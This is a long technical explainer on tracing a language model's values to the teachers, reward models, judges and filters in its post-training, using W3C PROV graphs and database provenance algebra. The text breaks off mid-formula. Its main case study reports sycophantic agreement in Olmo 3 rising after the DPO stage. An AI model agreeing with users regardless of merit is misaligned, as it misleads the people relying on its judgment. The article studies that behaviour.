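# Tracing where a model's values came from: teachers, reward models and judges

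## Which parts of training shape a model's values, and what would it mean to trace them?

A large language model acquires its behaviour in two phases. During pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it to answer questions, decline some of them, and write in a certain manner.

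People used to supply most of the material for post-training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes how models now write training answers, filter data, label preferences and grade outputs, and how many of those models were themselves trained on model-made data. So a model that favours one political party's opinions, or agrees too readily with its users, may have picked up that tendency from another model several steps back. A model's lineage is the record of the models, datasets and operations used to build it. How much a lineage can explain depends on what each component can contribute and on what it means to trace a value to a component.

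### From base model to assistant

The base model contributes its weights, the numbers that post-training then adjusts. Its values are hard to measure. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice survey questions and found that each picked the first option on at least 94.9% of them. The base models had not yet learned to reply with an option number, so their answers reflected a formatting habit rather than an opinion. The weights may still contain leanings that appear later.

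Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts, obtain a good answer to each, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, training lowers

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which grows whenever the model gives a low probability to a token that the answer contains. The formula makes no distinction between an answer's facts and its tone, its caution or its politics; the model learns whatever regularities the answers have. If another model wrote them, that model is the teacher, the model in training is the student, and the procedure is a kind of distillation. The teacher leaves its mark through text to imitate.

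Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a practical example. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 2.27 million SFT examples for the reasoning version at the smaller of two sizes. QwQ-32B wrote most of the newly generated answers in mathematics and code. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the chat prompts and to about 90,000 safety prompts. The safety answers would presumably reflect which requests the teacher refuses.

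A filter, which can be a rule or a model, decides which of the teacher's examples reach the student. The Olmo developers dropped examples that mentioned other model developers or had "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains". They evidently thought a student could pick up a teacher's politics along with its mathematics. Such a filter catches only what its rule can recognise, and it adds no text, but it changes what the student sees. Sometimes the filter is itself a model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, to make chat data for the NVIDIA model of that name, developers sampled several responses per prompt from GLM-5 and had a reward model select the best. The chosen answers therefore reflect both the model that wrote them and the model that picked them.

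Preference optimisation works on pairs. Each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and training moves the model towards the first and away from the second. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. Let u be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model now gives the chosen response and the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and let v be the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss for the pair is

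loss = −log σ(β(u − v))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Only the gap between u and v matters. Three things can therefore leave a mark: the model that wrote the chosen response, the model that wrote the rejected one, and whatever decided which was which.

For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers built preference pairs without judging each one. They took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model would generally do better. Further SFT on the Qwen3 32B responses made the student worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with bad ones. A model whose output the student learns to avoid is therefore also an ancestor. Another Olmo 3 preference set does use a judge, meaning a language model that compares, grades or filters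 responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 labeled the winners and losers of 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 open models.

The older way to train a model on preferences uses a separate reward model. This model, which usually starts from its own base model, learns from labelled pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates complete responses, or rollouts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The policy receives only these scores from the reward model, not text. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO uses neither a reward model nor this reinforcement learning loop.

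One widespread algorithm for the adjustment is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each receives an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight responses. If four score 1 and four score 0, the advantages are about +1 and −1. If only one scores 1, its advantage is about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no push in any direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". Olmo 3 drops the division by the standard deviation because that division inflates the weight of very easy and very hard prompts. A reward model may therefore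 have a strong leaning and still pass on none of it, if the policy's responses never differ on the point in question.

Scores can also come from sources other than a reward model. A program can mark answers that are checkable, as in mathematics or code. For open-ended chat, the Olmo developers prompted Qwen3 32B to grade each response between 0 and 1. The same model had written the chosen responses in the preference pairs, so it entered the lineage as both a teacher and a judge.

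A written specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave, can also shape values, but a person or another model has to apply it. It may be used as a prompt for a judge, instructions to a teacher, or guidance for human annotators. A rubric, or list of grading criteria, is a modest example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on rubric-guided data for tasks that no program can check. A different judge could well give different scores using the same rubric, so it is hard to attribute the resulting values to the rubric alone.

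Training stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the released checkpoints of several open models and finds that Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, while one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, after two other rounds of reinforcement learning.

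### Values as something a test can count

For tracing, a model's values are tendencies in what it writes and does. Each tendency, or trait, must be something a test can count and compare between models. Tracing these traits doesn't require a view on whether a model holds values the way a person does.

Agreement with a group's survey answers is one such measure. Liu and colleagues took questions from surveys of the American public and kept those on which the majority answers of two groups, Democrats and Republicans for instance, fell on opposite sides of the scale. They then counted the questions on which a model's answer matched each group's majority:

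agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A model that matches the Democratic majority on 54 questions, the Republican majority on 36 and neither on 10 scores 54/90, or 0.6, where 0.5 means equal alignment. The score is easy to reproduce but somewhat crude. On many of the questions, the two groups' full answer distributions look much alike, so counting majorities makes the groups seem further apart than they are. Liu and colleagues repeated their main analysis with full distributions and reached the same overall conclusions. However, the ranking of training methods by how much they exaggerate an imbalance in the data could change, because any measured trait depends partly on how it is measured.

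Other measures track how often a model does something in a test scenario, such as siding with a user's view whatever its merits (sycophantic agreement). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers could see when the change happened because the developers had released a checkpoint from each stage. It is harder to tell which of the models behind the DPO stage was responsible.

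### Six models and three questions

A simplified pipeline helps to distinguish the possible sources of a model's values. Developers fine-tune a base model B on answers that a teacher T wrote, then train it by reinforcement learning against a reward model R to produce the finished model M. R's developers made it by training another base model, C, on pairs of responses that a judge J had labelled.

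| Model | Role | Route to M | A real counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | base of M | weights | the Olmo 3 base model |
| T | teacher | text that M imitates | DeepSeek R1, for Olmo 3's safety answers |
| R | reward model | scores on M's rollouts | the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super |
| C | base of R | weights of R, then R's scores | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, under that reward model |
| J | judge | labels for R's training pairs, then R's scores | GPT-4.1, which labelled pairs for Olmo 3's DPO stage |

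The counterparts come from different pipelines, and the last is only a loose match, because Olmo 3's preference pairs were used directly in DPO, without a reward model. The link from C to R to M is real, though. Adhikesaven and colleagues had to piece it together from the Nemotron report and the documentation for the reward model and its preference data.

Suppose M scores 0.70 for agreement with Democrats, and someone wants to trace this score to T. That could mean any of three things.

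Tracing a model M's values to another model T could mean only establishing whether T was used in M's development. A complete record of that development would settle the question, but real records are incomplete. Adhikesaven and colleagues say that they recover only declared dependencies, which are a lower bound on the true ones. Filters and judges often leave little or no identifiable trace in the weights, so disclosure may be the only evidence that they were used. The answer also depends on what counts as use. Adhikesaven and colleagues separate direct dependencies, which affect the training or the weights, from indirect ones, such as a model whose evaluation results influenced the developers' decisions. Under either definition, the answer describes M's history and implies nothing about M's opinions.

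Tracing could also mean asking whether a trait passed from T to its student, which requires a comparison. Liu and colleagues prepared pairs of teachers with opposite leanings, had both teachers in each pair answer the same task questions, and trained copies of one student on the two sets of answers. The difference between the students' agreement scores is the preference gap. Since the questions and the starting student are the same, a consistent gap suggests that the teachers' answers caused it. They found such gaps even though the task questions didn't ask for opinions. A gap shows that this kind of teacher can pass this kind of trait to this kind of student, but M later went through reinforcement learning, which might have erased or strengthened the trait.

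The most demanding version of the question is whether T caused the 0.70. The answer depends on what M would have been like otherwise, and full attribution, meaning a statement of how much of a behaviour a source caused, requires that answer. Suppose the developers replace T's answers with those of another teacher, repeat everything else, and get a model that scores 0.62. In that pipeline, with that replacement, the choice of teacher made a difference of 0.08. If the new model also scores 0.70, T may still have passed its leaning to M during SFT, but R's scores might have drawn the policy to the same place from either starting point. In that case, T was used and its trait passed to M, but it made no difference to the outcome. Conversely, J wrote nothing that M was trained on, but its labels shaped R, and R's scores could account for most of the result.

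The Olmo 3 sycophancy result traces the behavior part of the way to its source. Comparing checkpoints places the rise in sycophancy at the DPO stage. To get closer to a source, the researchers trained separate versions on the two main kinds of preference data. The version trained only on GPT-judged pairs was less sycophantic than the one trained on pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model. Because this experiment changed the training data directly, it is considerably more informative than comparing checkpoints. It still leaves open whether the stronger model's responses, the weaker model's responses or the contrast between them made the second version more sycophantic.

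### Where current pipelines depart from the example

T is rarely one model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for the SFT stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, developers used Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming, and refreshed the chat data with responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. The chat teachers may not be the only source of M's opinions, since one of the task datasets Liu and colleagues used in measuring preference gaps was grade-school mathematics.

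More disruptive for tracing is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes nothing. The student generates a response and the teacher scores every token of it. In one common form the score is

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

which is positive where the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. DeepSeek-V4's developers merged more than ten specialist teachers into one model this way, in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage of their previous pipeline. Such a teacher has T's job but reaches M by R's route. An archive of the training text would contain the student's words and none of the teacher's. Nor could anyone test the teacher's influence by swapping answers in a stored file: a different teacher changes the student, the changed student writes different responses, and the whole run has to be done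 again.

One model can also fill more than one of these roles. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself. Developers at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, add a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt and train the model to respond without the hint as it does with it. The teacher there adds no outside lineage, and the hint is what could introduce a new value. In DeepSeek-V4 the policy also serves as its own reward model, so M and R share one set of weights and change together.

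Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers distilled specialist teachers into the student, started new teachers from the improved student, and distilled again, using an earlier version of the student as the teacher where no specialist existed. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own entry in a record of the model's ancestry, because a single entry for the whole model would list the model as its own ancestor.

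## How can a training pipeline be written down as a provenance graph?

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general notation for recording where things came from. *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines its data model, allows for use in any field. PROV has no term for a reward model or a judge, but a training pipeline fits it fairly well. The difficulty is in a few choices that the standard leaves to whoever writes the record. Some of them change which models count as ancestors of M, the finished model in the running example.

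### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file of answers or a particular set of weights. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. Five relations are enough to describe most of a pipeline.

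| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used(a, e) | activity a began to make use of entity e | fine-tuning used the teacher's answers |
| wasGeneratedBy(e, a) | activity a finished producing e, which did not exist before | fine-tuning produced a checkpoint |
| wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1) | e2 is a transformation or update of e1, or a new thing built on it | the checkpoint came from a base model |
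| wasAttributedTo(e, g) | agent g bears some responsibility for e | a company answers for the finished model |
| specializationOf(e2, e1) | e2 is a more specific version of the same thing as e1 | a dated release of a model family |

PROV's name for wasAttributedTo is "attribution", but the relation is closer to authorship than to attribution in the causal sense.

### The running example, stage by stage

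The statements below use PROV-N, a notation that W3C designed for human readers. They omit the declarations and web prefixes of a complete file. First, the teacher T answers a set of prompts.

```
used(answering, sft_prompts)
used(answering, T)
wasGeneratedBy(answers, answering)
wasDerivedFrom(answers, sft_prompts)
wasDerivedFrom(answers, T)
```

Supervised fine-tuning on those prompts and answers turns the base model B into an intermediate checkpoint, S.

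```
used(sft, B)
used(sft, answers)
wasGeneratedBy(S, sft)
wasDerivedFrom(S, B)
wasDerivedFrom(S, answers)
```

Separately, the judge J labels pairs of responses.

```
used(labelling, pairs)
used(labelling, J)
used(labelling, judge_prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(labelled_pairs, labelling)
wasDerivedFrom(labelled_pairs, pairs)
wasDerivedFrom(labelled_pairs, J)
wasDerivedFrom(labelled_pairs, judge_prompt)
```

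The reward model R comes from its own base, C, and the labelled pairs.

```
used(reward_training, C)
used(reward_training, labelled_pairs)
wasGeneratedBy(R, reward_training)
wasDerivedFrom(R, C)
wasDerivedFrom(R, labelled_pairs)
```

Reinforcement learning then produces M.

```
used(rl, S)
used(rl, R)
used(rl, rl_prompts)
wasGeneratedBy(M, rl)
wasDerivedFrom(M, S)
wasDerivedFrom(M, R)
wasDerivedFrom(M, rl_prompts)
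```

W3C's *PROV-O* encodes the same model in a web ontology language, so SPARQL, the standard query language for such data, can search it. This query asks for every ancestor of M:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?ancestor
WHERE { ex:M prov:wasDerivedFrom+ ?ancestor }
```

The plus sign means "one or more steps". The query returns twelve entities: the models B, T, R, C and J, the checkpoint S, both sets of prompts, the teacher's answers, the pairs before and after labelling, and the judge's prompt. J is three steps back. The list doesn't weight or rank the entities, or show whether M needed two inputs together or could have come from either alone. Provenance polynomials, a notation from database research, can express that last distinction.

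### What counts as an ancestor

The wasDerivedFrom lines are needed because software can't infer that something an activity generated derives from something the same activity used. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) permits only the opposite inference here. If a record states that e2 derives from e1 through activity a, software may conclude that a used e1 and generated e2. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the finished painting doesn't derive from it.

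The same thing can happen in a training run. Suppose the developers switch to a new reward model, R2, at step 500, and later decide to ship the checkpoint from step 300. If the record treats the run as one activity, it shows that activity using R2 and generating the shipped checkpoint, even though R2 cannot have affected that checkpoint. Developers do ship numbered checkpoints. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, identifies the released model as iteration 29 of its reinforcement learning run.

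A looser query that follows wasGeneratedBy and used instead of wasDerivedFrom would return R2. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, so this query finds every true ancestor if the record is complete, but it can also return false ones. The stricter query returns only derivations the recorder asserted.

PROV gives the recorder no test for making that assertion. It requires only that the old entity had some influence on the new one, by "unspecified means". While the standard was still in draft, Miles (2011), a member of the working group, suggested on its mailing list that A eventually derives from B if a different B would have meant a different A. Applying that test properly to a trained model takes another training run. In practice, a recorder will write wasDerivedFrom because of how the procedure works. Fine-tuning fits the weights to the answers, so the answers presumably had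 some effect.

The plus sign in the query adds the assumption that an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor. De Nies states that PROV contains no such inference. Miles had given a counterexample on the mailing list. A web page derives from a pencil sketch, and the sketch derives from the pencil, but the page doesn't derive from the pencil, because it would have been the same if the sketch had been drawn in pen. Another participant replied that there were two sketches, a physical one made with the drawing tool and a conceptual one that led to the page. Miles accepted that someone could write it that way, but doubted that people would unless they already knew what others were asserting about the same sketch. Moreau, Groth and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Rationale of PROV* that the group never agreed on a transitive derivation and so did not define one. Any query may still treat derivation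 as transitive, as the one above does.

Miles's doubt applies well to language models, because different organisations document different links in the chain. Suppose a classifier, F, removes non-English answers before fine-tuning, and its makers trained it from a base model, D. The remaining answers derive from F, and F derives from D. But a classifier trained from another base model would have kept the same answers if it detected English equally well, and M would have been the same. The query still lists D. An ancestor is therefore only a possible source of a trait, because the trait must be passed on at every link to reach M.

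### Recording a judge and its prompt

PROV offers two ways to record J. It can be an entity that the labelling used, as above, or an agent responsible for the labelling:

```
wasAssociatedWith(labelling, J, judge_prompt)
wasAttributedTo(labelled_pairs, J)
```

The third argument of wasAssociatedWith is a plan, an entity that represents the steps an agent intends to follow. A judge's prompt or a rubric fits that description well.

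This version reads more naturally, since J does the judging, but it is a poor choice for tracing. If J appears only as an agent and the prompt only as its plan, the ancestor query returns ten entities instead of twelve. It omits J and its prompt because association and attribution are not derivation. A broader query over wasInfluencedBy, PROV's catch-all relation, would recover J but not the prompt, because the inference rules in De Nies's document cover an agent's influence on an activity and have no equivalent for a plan.

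A recorder can avoid the problem by using both forms, since PROV lets an agent also be an entity. The Moreau paper explains that the working group wanted agents to have their own provenance. It seems safest to record the judge's weights and prompt as entities that the activity used, each with a derivation line, and to keep the agent role for the company or team that ran the judge. The same convention suits teachers and reward models.

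In PROV, a missing plan can mean either that no plan existed or that nobody identified it, so leaving the plan out doesn't show that the judge ran without instructions.

### Checkpoints and loops

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights at every update, but an entity's fixed aspects do not change, so De Nies prescribes several entities, each with its own identifier. S becomes M0, and later updates produce M1, M2 and so on, each derived from the one before. A specializationOf statement can link each of them to a general entity called "the policy". Recording thousands of updates separately would be excessive. A reasonable minimum is one entity for each checkpoint that was released, evaluated or used by another activity.

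Entities that are too general can also make a query miss ancestors. PROV does not count specialization as influence, so a search along wasDerivedFrom will not follow specialization links. If J is identified only by its model family in the labelling entry, but its ancestry is recorded under a dated release, the search stops at the family name.

Loops come apart once the versions are separate. Suppose developers train a policy against a judge, retrain the judge on the new policy's responses, and repeat. With one entity for each model, M derives from J and J derives from M. That record is invalid, because PROV requires a source to have come into existence strictly before anything derived from it. Written in versions, the same history is valid:

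```
wasDerivedFrom(M1, M0)
wasDerivedFrom(M1, J1)
wasDerivedFrom(J2, J1)
wasDerivedFrom(J2, M1)
wasDerivedFrom(M2, M1)
wasDerivedFrom(M2, J2)
```

M1 is now an ancestor of M2 by two routes, through the weights and through the judge. Dates on the versions help readers, but PROV's validity check uses only the order of events, since clocks on different systems may disagree.

Real pipelines contain such loops. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge and a model that writes grading rubrics in alternating phases, holding one fixed while it updates the other, until the two converge. The graph needs a new version for each phase. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on human feedback is rarely a single pass in production, because developers keep updating the preference data and reward models. In the running example, R would often have to be split into successive versions R1, R2 and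 R3.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that developers alternate between fine-tuning models and merging them, and calls for standards that can handle cyclic provenance graphs. This repetition need not conflict with PROV, because every merge produces new weights, so a graph of model versions has no cycle. Missing information is probably the greater obstacle, since 86 of the lineage patterns in that study did not appear in the declared metadata.

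### What each entry has to contain

A graph that contains only names shows that J labelled some pairs, but a researcher needs more detail to repeat that stage or change one thing about it.

| Field | What it settles | Where it can go in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | which weights did the work | the entity's identifier |
| Prompt or rubric | what the component had to look for | a separate entity that the activity used |
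| Sampling settings | how random the output was, and how many responses there were per prompt | attributes of the activity |
| Share of examples touched | how far the component's reach extended | an attribute of the "used" statement |
| Position in training | what came before and after | derivations between stages, attributes within one |
| Rejected material | what the component selected against | a separate entity |

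*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) identifies a model's version by its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file that in practice changes whenever the file does. This works for open weights, but someone who can only reach a model through a company's interface has no file to hash and can record little more than the model's name and the dates of the calls.

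A judge's settings include the order in which it receives two responses. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a language model judge to compare websites and runs every comparison twice, swapping the sides the second time, because such judges are known to have a position bias. If a pipeline ran each comparison only once, the order is part of what produced the label.

The graph should break down each teacher's share of the examples by type. DeepSeek R1's safety answers made up about 4% of the fine-tuning examples for the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3, but they may have supplied much of the training data about refusing requests.

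The graph should also show which part of a dataset an activity used. *Rufus-Air* took its reinforcement learning prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. It used the dataset's responses and preference labels only for an offline analysis, and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, provided all the rewards. An entry reading "used HH-RLHF" would suggest that the preference labels had trained the model, so the entity should be the prompts alone. Even then, if a derivation line links the prompts to the full dataset, the ancestor query returns the dataset, including its labels. PROV can instead list the prompts as a member of a collection, but membership does not count as influence, so the query would not return the dataset at all.

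The losing responses in preference optimisation are ordinary inputs, because training used them and the model derives from them. Nothing later derives from the examples that a filter discards, so no ancestor query can find them. The record should therefore list both the kept set and the discarded set as outputs of the filtering activity, since comparing the two is the most direct way to see what the filter favoured.

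PROV can hold all of these details as attributes:

```
used(labelling, J, -, [prov:role="judge",
     ex:temperature="0", ex:share="0.35",
     ex:sides_swapped="yes"])
```

Only prov:role belongs to the standard. W3C assigns no meaning to attributes from other vocabularies, so unless two laboratories first agree on attribute names, they could write valid records of the same judge that no single query could compare.

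### Schemas and tools in use

Adhikesaven and colleagues provide the clearest published coverage of reward models and judges. Their schema is organised around operations and also includes filters. They consider existing model cards and datasheets "too flat" to represent dependencies that run through several stages.

Tools based on PROV mainly cover training runs and datasets. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes several, including MLflow2PROV, which builds PROV graphs from logged experiments and code repositories. *yProv4ML* (2025) presents a library that writes the provenance of a training process in PROV's JSON format, but leaves each sample's contribution to future work. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents so that errors can be followed through scientific workflows. A record of a judge's work needs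 much the same information.

Dataset metadata may be the easiest place to start. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, added PROV-based provenance to version 1.1 of Croissant, its format for describing datasets, and the new metadata can cover individual records. In principle, it could then record which teacher produced each answer and which judge produced each preference label. ODI, the Open Data Institute, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though that figure doesn't show how many include any lineage. *OpenDataArena* (2025) and *Tracing the Roots* (2026) automatically reconstruct the lineage of post-training datasets. The nodes in the *OpenDataArena* graph are datasets, so T and J would not have their own nodes.

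Software security has a similar approach, the bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of a product's components. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that AI systems need extensions to the existing software standards, partly because repeated fine-tuning creates complicated provenance chains. The fields proposed in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) include training data sources, class distributions and a description of any fine-tuning. That description could mention a reward model, but as free text it would be hard to query. Adoption of AI bills of materials is also limited, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes to low awareness and immature tools. It adds that Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks have no built-in provenance tracking.

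None of these formats can guarantee that a record is true. The documentation for prov, a Python package that implements the standard, describes PROV as recording provenance "as asserted". Validation checks only that a record is consistent, so if a developer leaves J out, the remaining graph still passes every check. PROV lets a recorder put statements into a named bundle with its own author and date, which separates a company's account from an outsider's reconstruction. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), provenance can establish which datasets were eligible for a training run, and cryptographic proofs can attest which batches and updates the run actually used.

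## Can provenance algebra calculate which source is responsible?

An ancestor query lists the possible sources of M but doesn't show how they combined. Database researchers faced the same problem because a query combines rows from several tables into new rows, and users wanted to know which input rows a particular output row came from. The algebra they developed can calculate how each example in a training dataset came to be there, but the calculation can't continue through a large network's training run.

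### Why, where and how

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2000), in *The Why and Where of Data Provenance*, distinguished two kinds of origin. Why-provenance is the input that contributed to a row's presence in the output. Where-provenance is the place the query copied a value from. Their example is a query that lists the name and telephone number of every employee with an above-average salary. An employee's presence on the list depends on the whole employee table, because every salary affects the average. The telephone number comes only from that employee's record.

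The distinction between where-provenance and why-provenance matters for judges. Suppose the teacher T answers a prompt, the judge J approves the answer, and the pipeline stores the prompt and answer as a training pair. The answer's where-provenance is T's output. J is only in the pair's why-provenance, so tracing the source of the words will never lead to J. The same is true of filters, and of reward models that select answers.

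Why-provenance can also separate alternatives. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, call a set of input rows a witness if it is enough to produce the output row. In their example, a query lists travel agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours offers two, so its output row has two witnesses, each made up of the agency's row and one of the tour rows. An older method merges these into one set of three rows, which hides that either tour would be enough.

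*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) extended provenance to record how a query uses each row. It gives every input row a symbol and calculates a polynomial for every output row, in which multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternative derivations. In the paper's example, one output row has the polynomial 2s² + rs, which means the query can derive it in two ways that use row s twice and one way that uses r and s together. Another output row has 2r² + rs. A list of contributing rows would be {r, s} for both, but only the second output row survives if someone deletes s.

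These polynomials follow the rules of school algebra without subtraction, a structure mathematicians call a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues proved that calculating the polynomial once and substituting values later gives the same result as running the query on those values. If the database holds five copies of r and one of s, then 2r² + rs gives 55, the number of copies of that output row. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) places polynomials at the top of a hierarchy of provenance types because the less detailed types can be derived from them.

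### A training pair with two possible teachers

Suppose T and a second teacher, U, both give the same short answer to a prompt. The pipeline merges the duplicates, and J labels the answer acceptable. Let x stand for the prompt, t and u for the two teachers' answers, and j for J's label. The training pair then has the polynomial

x·j·t + x·j·u

| Substitution (all other symbols 1) | Value | Meaning |
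|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1 | the pair stays, because U also gave the answer |
| j = 0 | 0 | the pair disappears |
| none | 2 | the pair has two derivations |
| t = 3, u = 2 | 5 | T gave the answer three times and U twice |

If U had instead rewritten a draft by T, the polynomial would be x·j·t·u, and deleting t would remove the pair. The ancestor query would list the same four inputs either way.

Setting j to zero deletes the judge's label but keeps the rule that only approved answers enter the dataset. Without a judge, developers might have dropped that rule too, and the pair would have stayed. The algebra calculates what follows from a stated change in the inputs, but someone still has to decide which change is relevant.

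The number of derivations is also less informative than it looks, because it depends partly on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows, but for the same output row, one produces the polynomial t and the other produces t² + t·t′. Deletion gives the same result for both queries because the row disappears without t and survives without t′.

### Responsibility as a score

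Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, built a score on deletion. An input is a counterfactual cause of an output if removing that input removes the output. It is an actual cause if it would become counterfactual once some set of other inputs, called a contingency, had gone. Its responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency)

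and an input that is not a cause scores 0.

Removing either j or x alone eliminates the training pair, so each has an empty smallest contingency and scores 1. Removing t alone does not eliminate the pair, because it can still be derived through u. Once u is removed, removing t eliminates the pair, so t's smallest contingency has one member and its score is 1/2. By symmetry, u also scores 1/2.

Meliou and colleagues tried the score on a film database, with a query for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. The results included "Musical", which was surprising. *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's one musical, scored 1/3, because the "Musical" result depends on it once two other directors named Burton are removed. *Manon Lescaut*, by the less famous Humphrey Burton, scored 1/5. The ranking put the more useful explanations near the top of an otherwise unordered list.

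The scores are not shares of the credit, since in the training pair they add up to 3. If nine more teachers had given the same answer, T's score would have fallen to 1/11, even though T had done nothing different.

The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst treats as possible causes. Meliou and colleagues let the user hold some inputs fixed. If U's answer is fixed, no permitted removal makes t decisive, and its score drops from 1/2 to 0. An auditor comparing teachers should therefore leave every teacher removable and probably hold the prompts fixed.

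For queries that only select and join rows, a computer can find all the actual causes quickly, but calculating their responsibility scores can be much harder. Meliou and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for some queries, including one that joins a table to itself through a table of ordered pairs. Preference data has this form when the chosen and rejected responses come from one pool. Calculating responsibility is trivial for a single stored pair, but may become infeasible for a question about the whole dataset, such as how responsible one response is for the dataset containing any pair of a certain type.

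### When removing an answer promotes another

All of this assumes that deleting an input can only remove outputs. *Provenance Circuits for Trees and Treelike Instances (Extended Version)* (2015) calls a query monotone if adding data never makes a true result false, and restricts semiring provenance to such queries. J's approval of individual answers is monotone because it treats each answer separately, but choosing the best of several answers is not.

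Suppose a reward model R scores answers from T, U and a third teacher, V, at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring answer. The stored pair has the polynomial x·r·t, where r stands for R's scoring. Without T, the pipeline would have kept U's answer. But the polynomial has no term for U's answer, so setting t = 0 to remove T makes it zero, which wrongly suggests a gap in the dataset.

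In GRPO, whether a response gets a positive advantage depends on the mean score of its group, much as an employee's place on Buneman's list depends on everyone's salary. Every response in the group is therefore part of the why-provenance of each response's advantage.

One remedy is to add a limited form of subtraction, called monus. The result of a ⊖ b is the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c, so 5 ⊖ 3 is 2 and 3 ⊖ 5 is 0. For true-or-false symbols, it means "a and not b". The three answers then have these conditions for entering the dataset:

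- T's answer: x and r and t
- U's answer: x and r and u and not t
- V's answer: x and r and v and not t and not u

If t is false, U's answer correctly takes T's place.

Subtraction has a cost, though. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, listed five laws that hold for difference in ordinary databases, and proved that no definition of difference can satisfy all of them in every semiring. Monus always satisfies four. The fifth is

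a·(b ⊖ c) = a·b ⊖ a·c

Provenance polynomials don't obey this law, although Amsterdamer and colleagues believed they did. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof. For example, if a = p + q, b = p and c = q, subtracting the coefficients of matching terms gives p² + pq on the left side and p² on the right. Two pipelines that always build the same dataset can therefore have different polynomials if one discards material before a join and the other discards it after. True-or-false expressions do obey the law, so the problem affects counting derivations but not determining whether a pair would remain.

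*Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) handles negation differently, using polynomials with paired symbols for a fact and its opposite. Summers (2026) writes in *Data Flow Control* that polynomials have "no universally accepted formulation" for difference and other non-monotone operations.

The conditions above also have the order of the three scores built in by hand. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, showed how to keep the values inside the expression. The best score becomes

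t⊗0.9 max u⊗0.8 max v⊗0.6

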